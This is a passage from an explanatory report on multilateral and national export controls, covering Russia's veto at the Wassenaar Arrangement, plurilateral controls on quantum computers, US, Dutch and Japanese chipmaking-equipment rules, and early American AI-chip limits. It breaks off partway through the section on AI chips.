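Russia had been able to veto additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists since 1996, but its veto became a much bigger problem after it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, another participating state, in February 2022. The United States and its allies wanted to control quantum computers, new chipmaking tools and industrial 3D printers, but could not get Russia's agreement. By the end of 2025 most participating states had put such goods on their own lists anyway.

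### How an entry reaches the list

A participating state that wants to control an item drafts an entry with technical thresholds and sends it to the others. Their engineers and licensing officials discuss the draft in the Experts Group, which the Netherlands chairs. They consider whether buyers could get the item from states outside the arrangement, whether governments could control it effectively, and whether an exporter could tell from the text which models need a licence. Much of the debate is about where to set the thresholds, because one set too low would also cover ordinary commercial goods.

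If the experts agree, the text goes to the plenary, the annual meeting of all participating states, usually held in December. The plenary adopts it by consensus, and each government then changes its own law. Exporters do not need a licence until their government does so.

A single state's objection can stop the text at either stage. If the objection comes in the Experts Group, the sponsor can offer a narrower version or try again the following year, but redrafting will not help if the objecting state does not want the control at all.

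### What Russia blocked and what still passed

Wassenaar's negotiations are confidential, and its public statements do not identify who objected to what. The clearest official account is the explanatory memorandum to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), which says that the regimes made few list changes in 2024 because of "the behaviour of Russia". The law firm Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) describes Wassenaar as effectively stalled since 2022 by Russia's veto of new dual-use entries.

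The Wassenaar Arrangement had not stalled completely, since it still agreed on changes in 2024 and 2025, all of which Russia must have accepted. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) reports new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making metal powders used in advanced 3D printing. In December 2025, besides the changes on lasers, cameras and seabed equipment, the plenary clarified or updated entries on ceramic composites and parachutes. It also dropped certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that it said no longer had military significance.

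The European Union's control list gives a good idea of what Russia would not accept. The Union numbers most entries by the regime they came from, and in 2025 it created a "500 series" for items that its member states had agreed to control but that no regime had adopted. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists these items, which include quantum computers, the cooling systems that keep them near absolute zero, scanning electron microscopes, advanced computing chips, several kinds of chipmaking equipment, and 3D printers. In 2024 Russia let through a control on making metal powder for 3D printing, while a control on the printers themselves failed.

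Press accounts sometimes attribute too much to Russia's veto. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) presents an update to the EU's control list as a way round Russia, and includes peptide synthesisers, machines that assemble short chains of amino acids, among the additions. But these machines are listed as Australia Group items, and Russia is not a member of that group.

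The veto does little to help Russia buy these goods directly, since Western sanctions already forbid most such sales. The veto has more effect on sales to other countries, including China and the trading centres through which Russian buyers obtain Western parts. Existing controls stay in force, so the German firm still needs a licence to export its milling machine.

South Korea was due to chair the next plenary in Vienna in December 2026, thirty years after the arrangement began work. No outcome was public early that month.

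### Quantum computers, from failed proposal to matching laws

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can represent combinations of 0 and 1. A large, reliable one could break much of the encryption in use today. Governments also expect quantum computers to help design materials and weapons, although most machines on the market are research tools.

The states that wanted to control these computers had worked out a detailed text at Wassenaar. When Wassenaar did not adopt it, they copied it into their own laws.

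| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| **2023** | Spain adds quantum computers to its national list |
| **1 April 2024** | British controls on quantum and other technologies take effect |
| **6 September 2024** | The United States creates entry 4A906 |
| **2 December 2024** | The United States recognises equivalent controls in 14 other states |
| **15 November 2025** | The European Union's entry 4A506 takes effect in all 27 member states |
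| **16 December 2025** | Britain replaces its 2024 entries with a version of the Union's |

The thresholds combine the number of qubits with their error rate. A machine with 34 to 99 working qubits needs a licence only if its error rate in a basic two-qubit operation is no higher than 1 in 10,000. This cutoff rises with the number of qubits, and a machine with 2,000 or more needs a licence whatever its error rate. Few, if any, computers on sale in 2024 met these thresholds, so the governments were mostly controlling future machines, and the entry probably stopped very few sales at first.

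This is a plurilateral control, which several states adopt in parallel by agreement among themselves, without a decision of an export control regime. Some commentators call the approach "Wassenaar minus one", although at first far more than one participating state was missing. At least 33 of Wassenaar's 42 participating states had this control by the end of 2025, counting the Union's members and the other states the United States had recognised.

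### The British entries

Britain added three entries, PL9013 to PL9015, to its national list. A government notice to exporters, *NTE 2024/04 The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), says the entries cover quantum, cryogenic and semiconductor technologies, 3D printing equipment and advanced materials, and that "like-minded countries" had made the same commitment. Exporters needed a licence for every destination outside the United Kingdom, including allies.

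Akin's *International Unilateral Export Controls*, a law firm's note to clients, quotes the government as also aiming to address weaknesses in the multilateral system. The firm took these weaknesses to mean the deadlock with Russia. When Britain replaced the entries in December 2025, it gave the new ones the same numbering as the European Union's, but Pillsbury warned that British, American and European controls still differ in scope.

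### The American licence exception

The United States used its rule to reward governments that adopted equivalent controls. *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), issued by the Commerce Department's export licensing agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a licence to export the new items anywhere in the world. License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) waives that requirement for countries with equivalent controls on the same item. The bureau keeps a public table of the countries that qualify.

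In December 2024, an American company could ship a listed quantum computer to Canada without a licence, because Canada had a matching control. It needed a licence to ship one to Poland, Brazil or China. Officials would apply a presumption of approval for Poland, decide case by case for Brazil, and apply a presumption of denial for China.

The IEC exception gave Poland's government a reason to adopt the control, since Polish laboratories could then buy American equipment without waiting for a licence. CoCom had also relied on American inducements, but the exception costs Washington less than the aid it gave Western Europe in 1949. The exception also gives the United States some influence over other countries' laws, because American officials decide whether a foreign control is equivalent.

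The bureau's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) shows how uneven the early cooperation was. In December 2024, fourteen partners qualified for quantum computers: Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Slovenia and Spain. Only Britain, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway qualified for the 3D printing equipment. The table's dates show when the United States recognised a control, sometimes long after the other country had adopted it, as with Spain.

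US law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A strict rule could have forced quantum laboratories to stop working with Chinese researchers. The bureau instead issued a general licence that allows such sharing if the company reports on it every year, and asked the public whether to tighten the terms later.

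Under the rule, Wassenaar is still the proper place for these controls. American law requires the government to keep seeking a regime's agreement to control items that the United States has listed on its own. In *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024), the bureau said that its partners had already reached "broad technical agreement" on the items. The failed negotiations had therefore produced a text that governments could adopt without starting again.

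### The European Union's legal problem

Acting alone was harder for the European Union. Its common list binds exporters in all 27 member states, and member states had insisted on keeping it close to the regimes' lists. Before the Union adopted its revised export control law in 2021, the Commission and the European Parliament wanted more room for EU-only controls but, according to SIPRI, member states resisted.

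Under the resulting law, Regulation 2021/821, the Commission can update the list itself through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council, where the governments sit, objects. But under Article 17, changes must conform to obligations and commitments that member states have "accepted as members" of the regimes or under treaties. The September 2024 update accordingly brought the list into line with the regimes' 2023 decisions.

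When Russia blocked new entries, the Commission had no regime decision to follow. Individual governments could still adopt national lists under Article 9, and several did. Table.Media's *Fragmented EU export control regime hinders companies* (2024) reports little coordination among them. A company in a country with strict controls then faced rules that its competitors elsewhere in the single market did not.

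Most goods also move freely between member states, so a trader could bring a machine from France to a country that did not control it and export it from there. Article 10 partly addresses this by letting one member state require a licence for an item on another's national list, but only if officials in the exporting country decide to use it.

The European Commission argued for more agile controls in its *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024). In May 2024, EU ministers suggested considering a new law for controls that the regimes had not formally accepted, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's trade commissioner, welcomed the ministers' commitment to bring into EU law the controls that Russia was blocking.

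The Commission used a quicker route, the delegated act. On 23 May 2025 the member states informed it that they had all accepted "further commitments" to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated this as the kind of commitment Article 17 requires and adopted the 500 series on 8 September, with effect from 15 November.

The Commission argues that a government can make a commitment as a member of Wassenaar before Wassenaar changes its list. Article 17 mentions "commitments" separately from "obligations" and does not say that the regime itself must have adopted them. All 27 governments had agreed to the controls, and neither the Council nor the Parliament stopped the act.

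A reasonable counterargument is that Wassenaar decides only by consensus, so it is odd to say that states accepted a promise as its members after consensus had failed. If a joint message to the Commission is enough, Article 17 no longer ties the list to the regimes in the way member states wanted in 2021. Cyprus is a smaller difficulty, because it does not belong to Wassenaar and cannot have accepted anything as a member. The word "also" may be there to allow for this. An exporter refused a licence could raise these points in court, where the governments' unanimous support would help the Commission but might not decide the case.

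The Union's new procedure avoids Russia's veto but may give each member something close to one. The Commission relied on a commitment from every member state, so a government that opposed a future control could withhold its agreement and weaken the legal basis for adding it.

### The 2026 update

The Commission used the same method a year later, announcing an update on 14 September 2026 that combined decisions Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had taken in 2025 with further commitments by member states. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) describes additions including tools for inspecting the masks used in advanced chipmaking, equipment for cleaning single wafers, more types of advanced computing chip, and 3D printers for explosives and similar materials. The update took effect on 20 November, according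 to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from a software company.

The Commission's power to make these updates ran for five years from September 2021. *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), issued in July 2026, asked for five more years and cited the Wassenaar commitments as one use of the power. The regulation had required the report at least nine months before the term ended, so it was more than seven months late. The report does not discuss whether Article 17 should be clearer.

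Putting an item on the Union's common list can make it easier to export to allies. Under one of the Union's general authorisations, a firm can send most items on the list, including the new ones, to a small group of friendly countries, such as the United States, Britain and Japan, without applying for an individual licence. National lists still exist, and the Commission published another compilation of them in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

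### Keep the forum, exclude Russia or start again

Governments have so far kept Wassenaar while adopting some controls outside it. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter of its 2026 yearbook, found "no significant efforts to dismantle the existing instruments" in 2025 and took this as a sign that many states still value them. It also found that a growing number of states had adopted controls on items that Wassenaar members had discussed but could not agree on.

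The strongest reason to keep the forum is that many governments use its lists. Molnár (2026), in *General Debate Statement*, called them a "public good" that any country can use. He heads Wassenaar's secretariat, so he has an interest in its survival, but Singapore, Malaysia and others do base their laws on lists drawn largely from the regimes. The forum also gives engineers from 42 governments a place to settle definitions, even when Russia later blocks the result.

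Acting outside Wassenaar has drawbacks. Its members tell one another when they refuse to export items on its lists, but quantum computers are not on those lists, so governments need another way to share refusals to sell them. Countries that copy the Union's list must also decide whether to adopt the 500 series. If Malaysia does, it will be applying controls chosen by the Union and its partners. That would make China's complaint about exclusive groups more convincing than it was when Russia, India and South Africa had all agreed to the entries.

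The case for excluding Russia is that a state at war with another participating state should not decide which technologies the rest control, or receive their confidential information about arms sales. Another consensus body, the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, set a precedent in January 1992, when it agreed that it could act without a state's consent if that state had grossly violated its commitments. It suspended Yugoslavia six months later. Wassenaar has no such rule, and Russia can block the adoption of one.

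The other members could stop inviting Russia, but that would break the procedure that gives Wassenaar's decisions their authority. Some might refuse to take part, such as India, which has kept close ties with Moscow. Russia would also lose any remaining reason to apply the common lists to its own exports, though that might matter little, given how poorly it kept its promises on arms sales to Iran.

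Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the US Commerce Department, and Emily Weinstein, then a researcher at Georgetown University, argued in 2022 for a new regime of close allies that make advanced technology. The existing regimes deal with particular weapons. Wolf and Weinstein wanted one that would exclude Russia and could also respond to human rights abuses and to broader strategic threats, such as China's use of civilian technology to strengthen its armed forces.

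A new regime could share refusals, agree on licensing policy and use a voting rule that no single member could exploit, but its founders would first have to agree on China. Wassenaar's members can accept a control on quantum computers without naming a target, but a body with the wider purpose that Wolf and Weinstein proposed would look much more like CoCom. The parallel lists let a government adopt the controls it likes and ignore the rest, which is probably why they have attracted more states than a new regime would have.

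## US, Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment, 2018–2024

In 2018 SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, ordered a machine that only the Dutch company ASML could supply. ASML never delivered it because the Dutch government would not license the export. The machine was on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, so the Dutch were applying a rule that Russia had also accepted. In 2022 the United States decided to keep a much wider range of chipmaking equipment from China. Most of it was not on any export-control regime's list, and the United States, the Netherlands and Japan each wrote their own rules.

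### What the machines do

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a thin silicon disc called a wafer. Deposition machines add a film of material, sometimes only a few atoms thick. Other machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the coating. Etching machines then cut away the material that the developed coating leaves exposed. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times.

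Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. Immersion deep ultraviolet machines use light of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, which air and glass absorb, so they work in a vacuum and focus the light with mirrors. A factory without EUV can still make very fine circuits by printing one layer in several immersion exposures, but this takes longer and each extra step can spoil the chip.

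*Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, published by the Washington research organisation CSIS, puts the combined Dutch and Japanese share of the market for the main lithography machines at more than 99 per cent in 2019. American firms lead in several kinds of deposition, etching and inspection equipment. Japanese firms also dominate the market for machines that apply and develop the light-sensitive coating.

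So few firms remain because each new generation costs more to develop. A Dutch or Japanese company that wanted to challenge an American leader might have had to spend billions of dollars for a small, unprofitable share of the market. Most firms specialised instead, which left chipmakers dependent on suppliers in all three countries.

### The licence the Dutch withheld

Accounts differ on when the Dutch stopped EUV exports to China. A note by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023), dates the restriction to 2018, while CSIS dates it to 2019, when ASML's export licence for the SMIC order expired and the government did not renew it. The Trump administration had lobbied hard to stop the exports, and Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, cite reports that American officials showed Dutch leaders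 classified intelligence about what China might do with the technology.

In an internal memo of October 2020, the Dutch defence ministry similarly argued that continued exports would make it more likely that a NATO member would one day have to defend itself against advanced weapons. The ministry also noted that the United States, the Netherlands' most important security partner, had made an "emphatic appeal" on EUV.

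The Dutch needed no new law for this. Wassenaar's list covers lithography machines with a light source shorter than 193 nanometres, which includes EUV. It also covers machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, but governments must work out that figure with a set formula:

smallest feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the lens gathers, and is about 1.35 in the best immersion machines. Wassenaar sets K at 0.35, so the result for an immersion machine is 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, and the machine is not controlled. The formula also does not account for repeated exposures. The Dutch could therefore use the agreed list to block exports of EUV machines, but not of the immersion machines that Chinese factories were buying.

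### Washington moves first

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted both advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added an entry to the control list that, according to CSIS, covers 11 types of machine with no foreign substitute. American firms now needed a licence to send these machines to China. Officials would refuse by default if a Chinese company owned the factory, and would decide case by case if the owner was from the United States or a friendly country. South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers soon received one-year authorisations to keep supplying their plants in China.

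The rule also covered ordinary equipment bound for advanced factories. The bureau counted a factory as advanced if it made processor chips of 16 nanometres or less, and set equivalent limits for two kinds of memory chip. Chipmakers label each generation of processors in nanometres, though the label no longer measures any particular part. An American supplier needed a licence to sell a general-purpose etching machine to a SMIC plant making 14-nanometre chips, but not to one making 28-nanometre chips.

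American citizens and companies also needed a licence to help an advanced Chinese chip factory, even with equipment that contained nothing American. An American engineer, for example, needed one to service a Japanese machine there. Until then, such limits on personal services had generally applied only when the person knew that the work would help a weapons programme. The bureau argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it too hard to tell whether work would do so, so it treated support for advanced chipmaking as possible support for weapons of mass destruction. Allen and Goldston call this judgement novel.

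None of these controls came from a multilateral regime's list. The US Bureau of Industry and Security called its equipment control unilateral and said it would replace it with a multilateral control if a regime adopted one. Citing urgency, the bureau put the rule into effect before asking for public comment.

According to CSIS, Washington acted without waiting for its allies because Chinese companies expected controls and were buying equipment as fast as they could. CSIS also says American officials wanted to show that they would not ask allies to accept losses that American firms had been spared.

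The American rule was risky because it shut American firms out of part of a large market and gave Dutch and Japanese firms a new reason to develop competing machines. CSIS estimated that China would have needed decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. One American official told Reuters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time" if other countries did not join.

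### What is known of the January 2023 understanding

Officials from the three countries reached an agreement at a meeting on 27 January 2023. They published no text, and some told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because they still had details to settle. According to a person quoted by Mayer Brown, the Dutch and Japanese wanted secrecy because they feared Chinese retaliation against their companies.

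People who knew the terms of the agreement confirmed to CSIS that the Dutch and Japanese would restrict exports of advanced lithography machines and keep their companies from supplying replacements for equipment that American firms could no longer sell. Kevin Wolf, the former Commerce Department official who had proposed a new regime of close allies, told a Senate committee that under the agreement the allies would not restrict their citizens' work in Chinese factories, blacklist particular Chinese companies or stop sales to Chinese firms that build chipmaking equipment.

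The rules published later confirm most of this. Before they appeared, CSIS correctly expected immersion lithography to be the new dividing line. It also expected the allies to copy the American distinction between Chinese-owned and foreign-owned factories, but the published Dutch rule contains none.

The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced her government's plan in a letter to parliament on 8 March, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). She mentioned talks with "international partners" but named neither the United States nor China. Her aims were to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted military uses, avoid long-term strategic dependence, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. The last aim is partly economic, which gives some support to China's complaint that suppliers use security controls to stay ahead.

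Japan published draft rules on 31 March. It issued the final rules on 23 May and applied them from 23 July, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. The Dutch minister signed her order on 23 June, and it took effect on 1 September.

### The three sets of rules compared

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
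| **Items** | 11 types of machine in October 2022, more in October 2023 | Six kinds of equipment or parts, with related software and technology | 23 kinds of equipment or parts |
| **Immersion lithography** | Added in October 2023 | Features of 45 nm or less with K at 0.25, and an alignment error of 1.50 nm or less | Features of 45 nm or less with K at 0.25; no alignment limit |
| **Named target** | China; also Macau from January 2023 and other places under a US arms embargo from October 2023 | None | None |
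| **Servicing** | Americans need a licence to support advanced Chinese factories | No general ban on staff servicing machines; listed parts, software and technology need a licence | No general ban on staff servicing machines; listed technology needs a licence |
| **Licensing policy** | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned advanced factories | Case by case | No presumption of denial; simpler licences for trusted countries |

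The Dutch controls in *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023) include lithography equipment, three kinds of deposition machine and the thin protective covers for EUV masks. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023) sets out the thresholds in Japan's March draft. Japan's final list has 23 items, of which 11 are for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection, according to *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (International Energy Agency, 2024).

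Both allies extended control to immersion machines by lowering K in Wassenaar's resolution formula to 0.25. The formula then gives the best immersion machine a resolution of about 36 nanometres, which means it needs a licence. A machine that uses the same light without water has a numerical aperture of about 0.93 and a resolution of about 52 nanometres, so it needs no licence. The new K is also more realistic, since it is roughly the physical limit for a single exposure.

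The Dutch then narrowed their control to machines that could align a new pattern with an earlier one to within 1.50 nanometres. This precision matters most when a factory prints one layer in several exposures. ASML's older immersion machines were slightly less precise, so the company could still sell them to China without a Dutch licence. Chinese chipmakers could also use those machines to make advanced chips, although with more defects.

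The Dutch expected only 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year afterwards, because few companies make the listed machines. About 10 Japanese companies, including Tokyo Electron, needed licences, according to the South China Morning Post's *Japan restricts chipmaking equipment exports as US seeks to contain China*.

The Netherlands and Japan both denied singling out China. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls the step "country-neutral", and Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said his government did not have one particular country in mind. But Nakagawa and colleagues explain that a Japanese exporter can use a general licence to send the listed machines to the United States. For China, it needs either an individual licence for each sale or a special licence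 for a regular customer. China's factories were also among the largest buyers of this equipment, so a licence requirement for every destination affected them most.

### The laws the allies used

Neither the Netherlands nor Japan had to pass a new act. The Dutch relied on Article 9 of the European Union's export control law, which lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. A Dutch decree gives that power to the trade minister. CSIS had expected the Dutch to use Article 4, which requires a connection to weapons of mass destruction or missiles. Article 9 gave them more freedom because they could also cite conventional weapons and the long-term security of their allies.

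Japan imposed its controls under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which allows controls on goods whose export could obstruct international peace and security. A cabinet order under the act already covered chipmaking equipment in general terms, so the trade ministry only had to amend the technical details, raising the number of controlled categories from 10 to 33. Japan had strengthened the act in 1987 after the Toshiba Machine Company broke CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union nine-axis milling machines for submarine propellers.

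The allies' export-control laws work well for controlling listed goods. But Allen and Goldston found that these laws rarely let allies use other powers that American officials have, such as blacklisting a company for reasons unrelated to weapons of mass destruction or claiming authority over goods made in another country. German officials told Allen and Goldston that restrictions on a single country would need a sanctions decision, which requires unanimity in the European Union.

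A control limited to exports from one country can be easy to avoid. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese suppliers moved some of their production to subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal but defeated the purpose of the control.

Allen and Goldston conclude that the allies found enough legal authority when they decided to act, so weak legal powers cannot fully explain why they did less than Washington wanted. Germany had the power to add national controls but was reluctant in early 2024 to block sales to China of optical parts made by Zeiss, which also supplies the optics for ASML's EUV machines. In July 2024 it added wafer inspection and etching equipment to its national control list.

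### Why they did not wait for Wassenaar

Schreinemacher told parliament that she would have preferred a Wassenaar control because it would be the most effective. She planned to propose one but thought it had little chance because Russia could block it, so she prepared a national list at the same time.

Wassenaar's slowness would have been a problem even without Russia. CSIS estimates that adding an item to its lists can take up to three years, and Chinese factories could have bought a great deal of equipment in that time.

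Allen and Goldston add that Wassenaar's founding text forbids controls aimed at a particular state. This explains the lists of machines less well, because Wassenaar leaves each government to decide on its own licences. The United States could have proposed an entry that named no country and then refused every Chinese application, almost exactly as the Dutch had done with EUV. The rule was a bigger obstacle to the rest of the American policy, since India as well as Russia would probably have opposed a common ban on helping Chinese factories.

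### Tighter rules, and an exemption for allies

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the US equipment controls, with the stated aims of addressing comments on the earlier rules and making the controls more effective. It extended them to more machines, including immersion lithography machines with an alignment error of up to 2.40 nanometres, and so covered some older ASML models that the Dutch had left uncontrolled.

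American export controls normally apply to a foreign machine only if American parts make up a certain share of its value. For these ASML models, the bureau lowered that threshold to zero when the buyer was an advanced Chinese factory, unless the exporting country had its own export controls on the machine. ASML therefore needed American permission for some sales that were legal under Dutch law.

In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licence requirement to the older immersion machines through the Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024). The change tightened Dutch controls but also returned the decision to the Dutch government, because ASML could then apply for licences in The Hague instead of Washington. The government had also reportedly declined to renew a licence that let ASML service machines already in China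 and supply spare parts for them.

On 2 December 2024 the United States added 140 companies to its blacklist, the Entity List. It also claimed authority over much more foreign equipment through two new foreign direct product rules, which require an American licence for some goods made abroad with American technology. One rule applies to certain advanced machines bound for China, and the other to a wider range of equipment for particular blacklisted factories.

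Suppose a South Korean company sells one of these blacklisted factories a deposition machine designed and built in South Korea. The machine contains a control chip that a Taiwanese plant made with an American tool. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), such a chip is enough to bring the machine under American law. The rule also tells exporters to presume that any chip was made with at least one American tool. Since almost every modern machine contains a chip, the company would almost certainly need an American licence.

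A Japanese company selling the same machine from Japan would not need an American licence, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* exempts 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany. But if the company shipped from a factory in Malaysia, it would need an American licence to sell one category of equipment to the blacklisted factories.

The bureau explained that the exempt governments belong to multilateral regimes and have the authority to control the important equipment. This does not fully explain the exemptions, because South Korea belongs to all four regimes and is not exempt. Its exporters could gain an exemption if their government adopted equivalent controls. Like the licence exception for quantum computers, the exemption rewards governments for following American policy, but a government that refuses to match the controls now risks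 having Washington regulate its companies directly. American officials also treated regime membership as a sign of trustworthiness while enforcing controls that no regime had approved.

The Netherlands and Japan both prepared further controls in January 2025. The Dutch added inspection and measurement equipment to their controls from 1 April, through an order published in the government gazette, Staatscourant (2025). Japan proposed tighter limits on testing equipment and design software, according to CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025).

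### Did the controls slow China?

Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans in March 2023 but did not enforce them until July and September. This gave companies time to prepare for the rules, but it also gave their Chinese customers months to stockpile. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis cited by Allen and Goldston. Most came from the Netherlands and Japan.

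China's purchases of chipmaking equipment stayed high after the rules took effect. It spent about $28 billion in 2022, $37 billion in 2023 and $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. China bought around half of the equipment that Japan sold in the first three quarters of 2024. Its share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023 and 41 per cent in 2024, then fell to about a third in 2025. ASML expected China to account for about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026.

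The three governments had not tried to close the Chinese market, and these figures show that it stayed open. Most Chinese factories make older kinds of chip and could still buy the equipment to make them. Stockpiling also led to some purchases being made earlier, which may explain part of the later fall. The more serious concern is that a factory can buy a machine for older chips and then use it for advanced ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in December 2024 that its controls had been effective, but that Chinese firms of concern were still buying foreign equipment made with American technology.

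By mid-2022, before the October rules, SMIC had made a simple 7-nanometre chip by using repeated exposures on immersion machines. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a more complex 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. The phone showed that the controls had come too late to keep SMIC from reaching 7 nanometres, but not what SMIC would have made with unrestricted access to newer equipment.

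TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, began mass production of 7-nanometre chips in 2018, five years before Huawei's phone. In late 2025 Huawei released another phone with a processor made using an improved SMIC process. The analysis firm TechInsights found that the processor's circuits were still less dense than those of the 5-nanometre chips TSMC had been making since 2020. By late 2025 TSMC was starting to produce 2-nanometre chips. SMIC had kept advancing but had not caught up. It was already behind before 2018, so the controls cannot account for the whole gap.

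The oldest control, on EUV machines, probably accounts for more of the gap than the later ones. Without the EUV machine it had ordered, SMIC needs more steps to make each advanced chip and probably discards a larger share as faulty. Chinese engineers have since tried to build their own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

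Chinese suppliers of other equipment have grown quickly. Naura, the largest, doubled its annual revenue between 2022 and 2024, to about 30 billion yuan (roughly $4 billion), and grew by almost another 30 per cent in the first half of 2025. The controls helped by giving Chinese factories a strong reason to buy from suppliers that no foreign government could cut off. Chinese policy also helped. Beijing had subsidised the industry for years before 2022, and Reuters reported in late 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic firms.

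This growth could eventually make the controls useless, but it does not mean they have already failed. If Chinese factories can make large numbers of competitive advanced chips with domestic machines by 2030, the three governments will have delayed China by some years and lost much of their largest export market. Whether the delay was worth the lost sales would depend on how the governments and their chipmakers used the time.

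## AI chips, Pax Silica and pressure on allies, 2025–2026

The equipment controls limit China's ability to make advanced AI chips, and a second set of American rules, also from October 2022, limits its ability to buy them. No export control regime approved either set. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration loosened the limits on buying chips, while members of Congress tried to make the Netherlands and Japan tighten their limits on equipment.

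### Why finished chips are harder to control

ASML can keep track of its EUV machines because each one weighs about 180 tonnes and needs the company's engineers to install and maintain it. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, sells millions of them a year. Most go into servers that other firms assemble and resell, and a server holding eight chips fits on a pallet.

American officials decide which chips need a licence mainly by this measure:

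total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs an export licence for China. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and scores about 15,800. The newer B200, from the Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000. Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, which scores about 2,400.

Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said on 3 December 2026 that the gaps in these controls included intermediaries in third countries, smuggling, and remote access to chips in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

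A sale through a third country can begin legally. A cloud company in Singapore can buy servers for a data centre in Malaysia and breaks no export rule unless it later sends them somewhere forbidden. Nvidia stopped selling to one Singapore company, Megaspeed, in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that Megaspeed apparently "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He also said he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

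Smugglers conceal the real buyer from the start. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men tied to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, in a multibillion-dollar smuggling case (Reuters, *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators*, 2026).

A Chinese developer can rent chips in Malaysia, train a model on them over the internet and download the result, without any chips being shipped to China. American export law generally covers moving a chip, not using one from abroad. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned data-centre operators that they might need a licence if they knew a customer was working on weapons or military intelligence, but operators seldom know what a customer's model is for.

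### From country tiers to case-by-case sales

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Companies could send AI chips fairly freely to 18 close allies, including the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan. China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes stayed cut off. Most other countries received quotas of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027 and could get more by meeting security conditions.

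Poland and Switzerland belong to all four of the older export control regimes, but the rule left both out of the top tier and gave them quotas. It also split the European Union, placing ten member states in the top tier and seventeen below it, and the European Commission objected.

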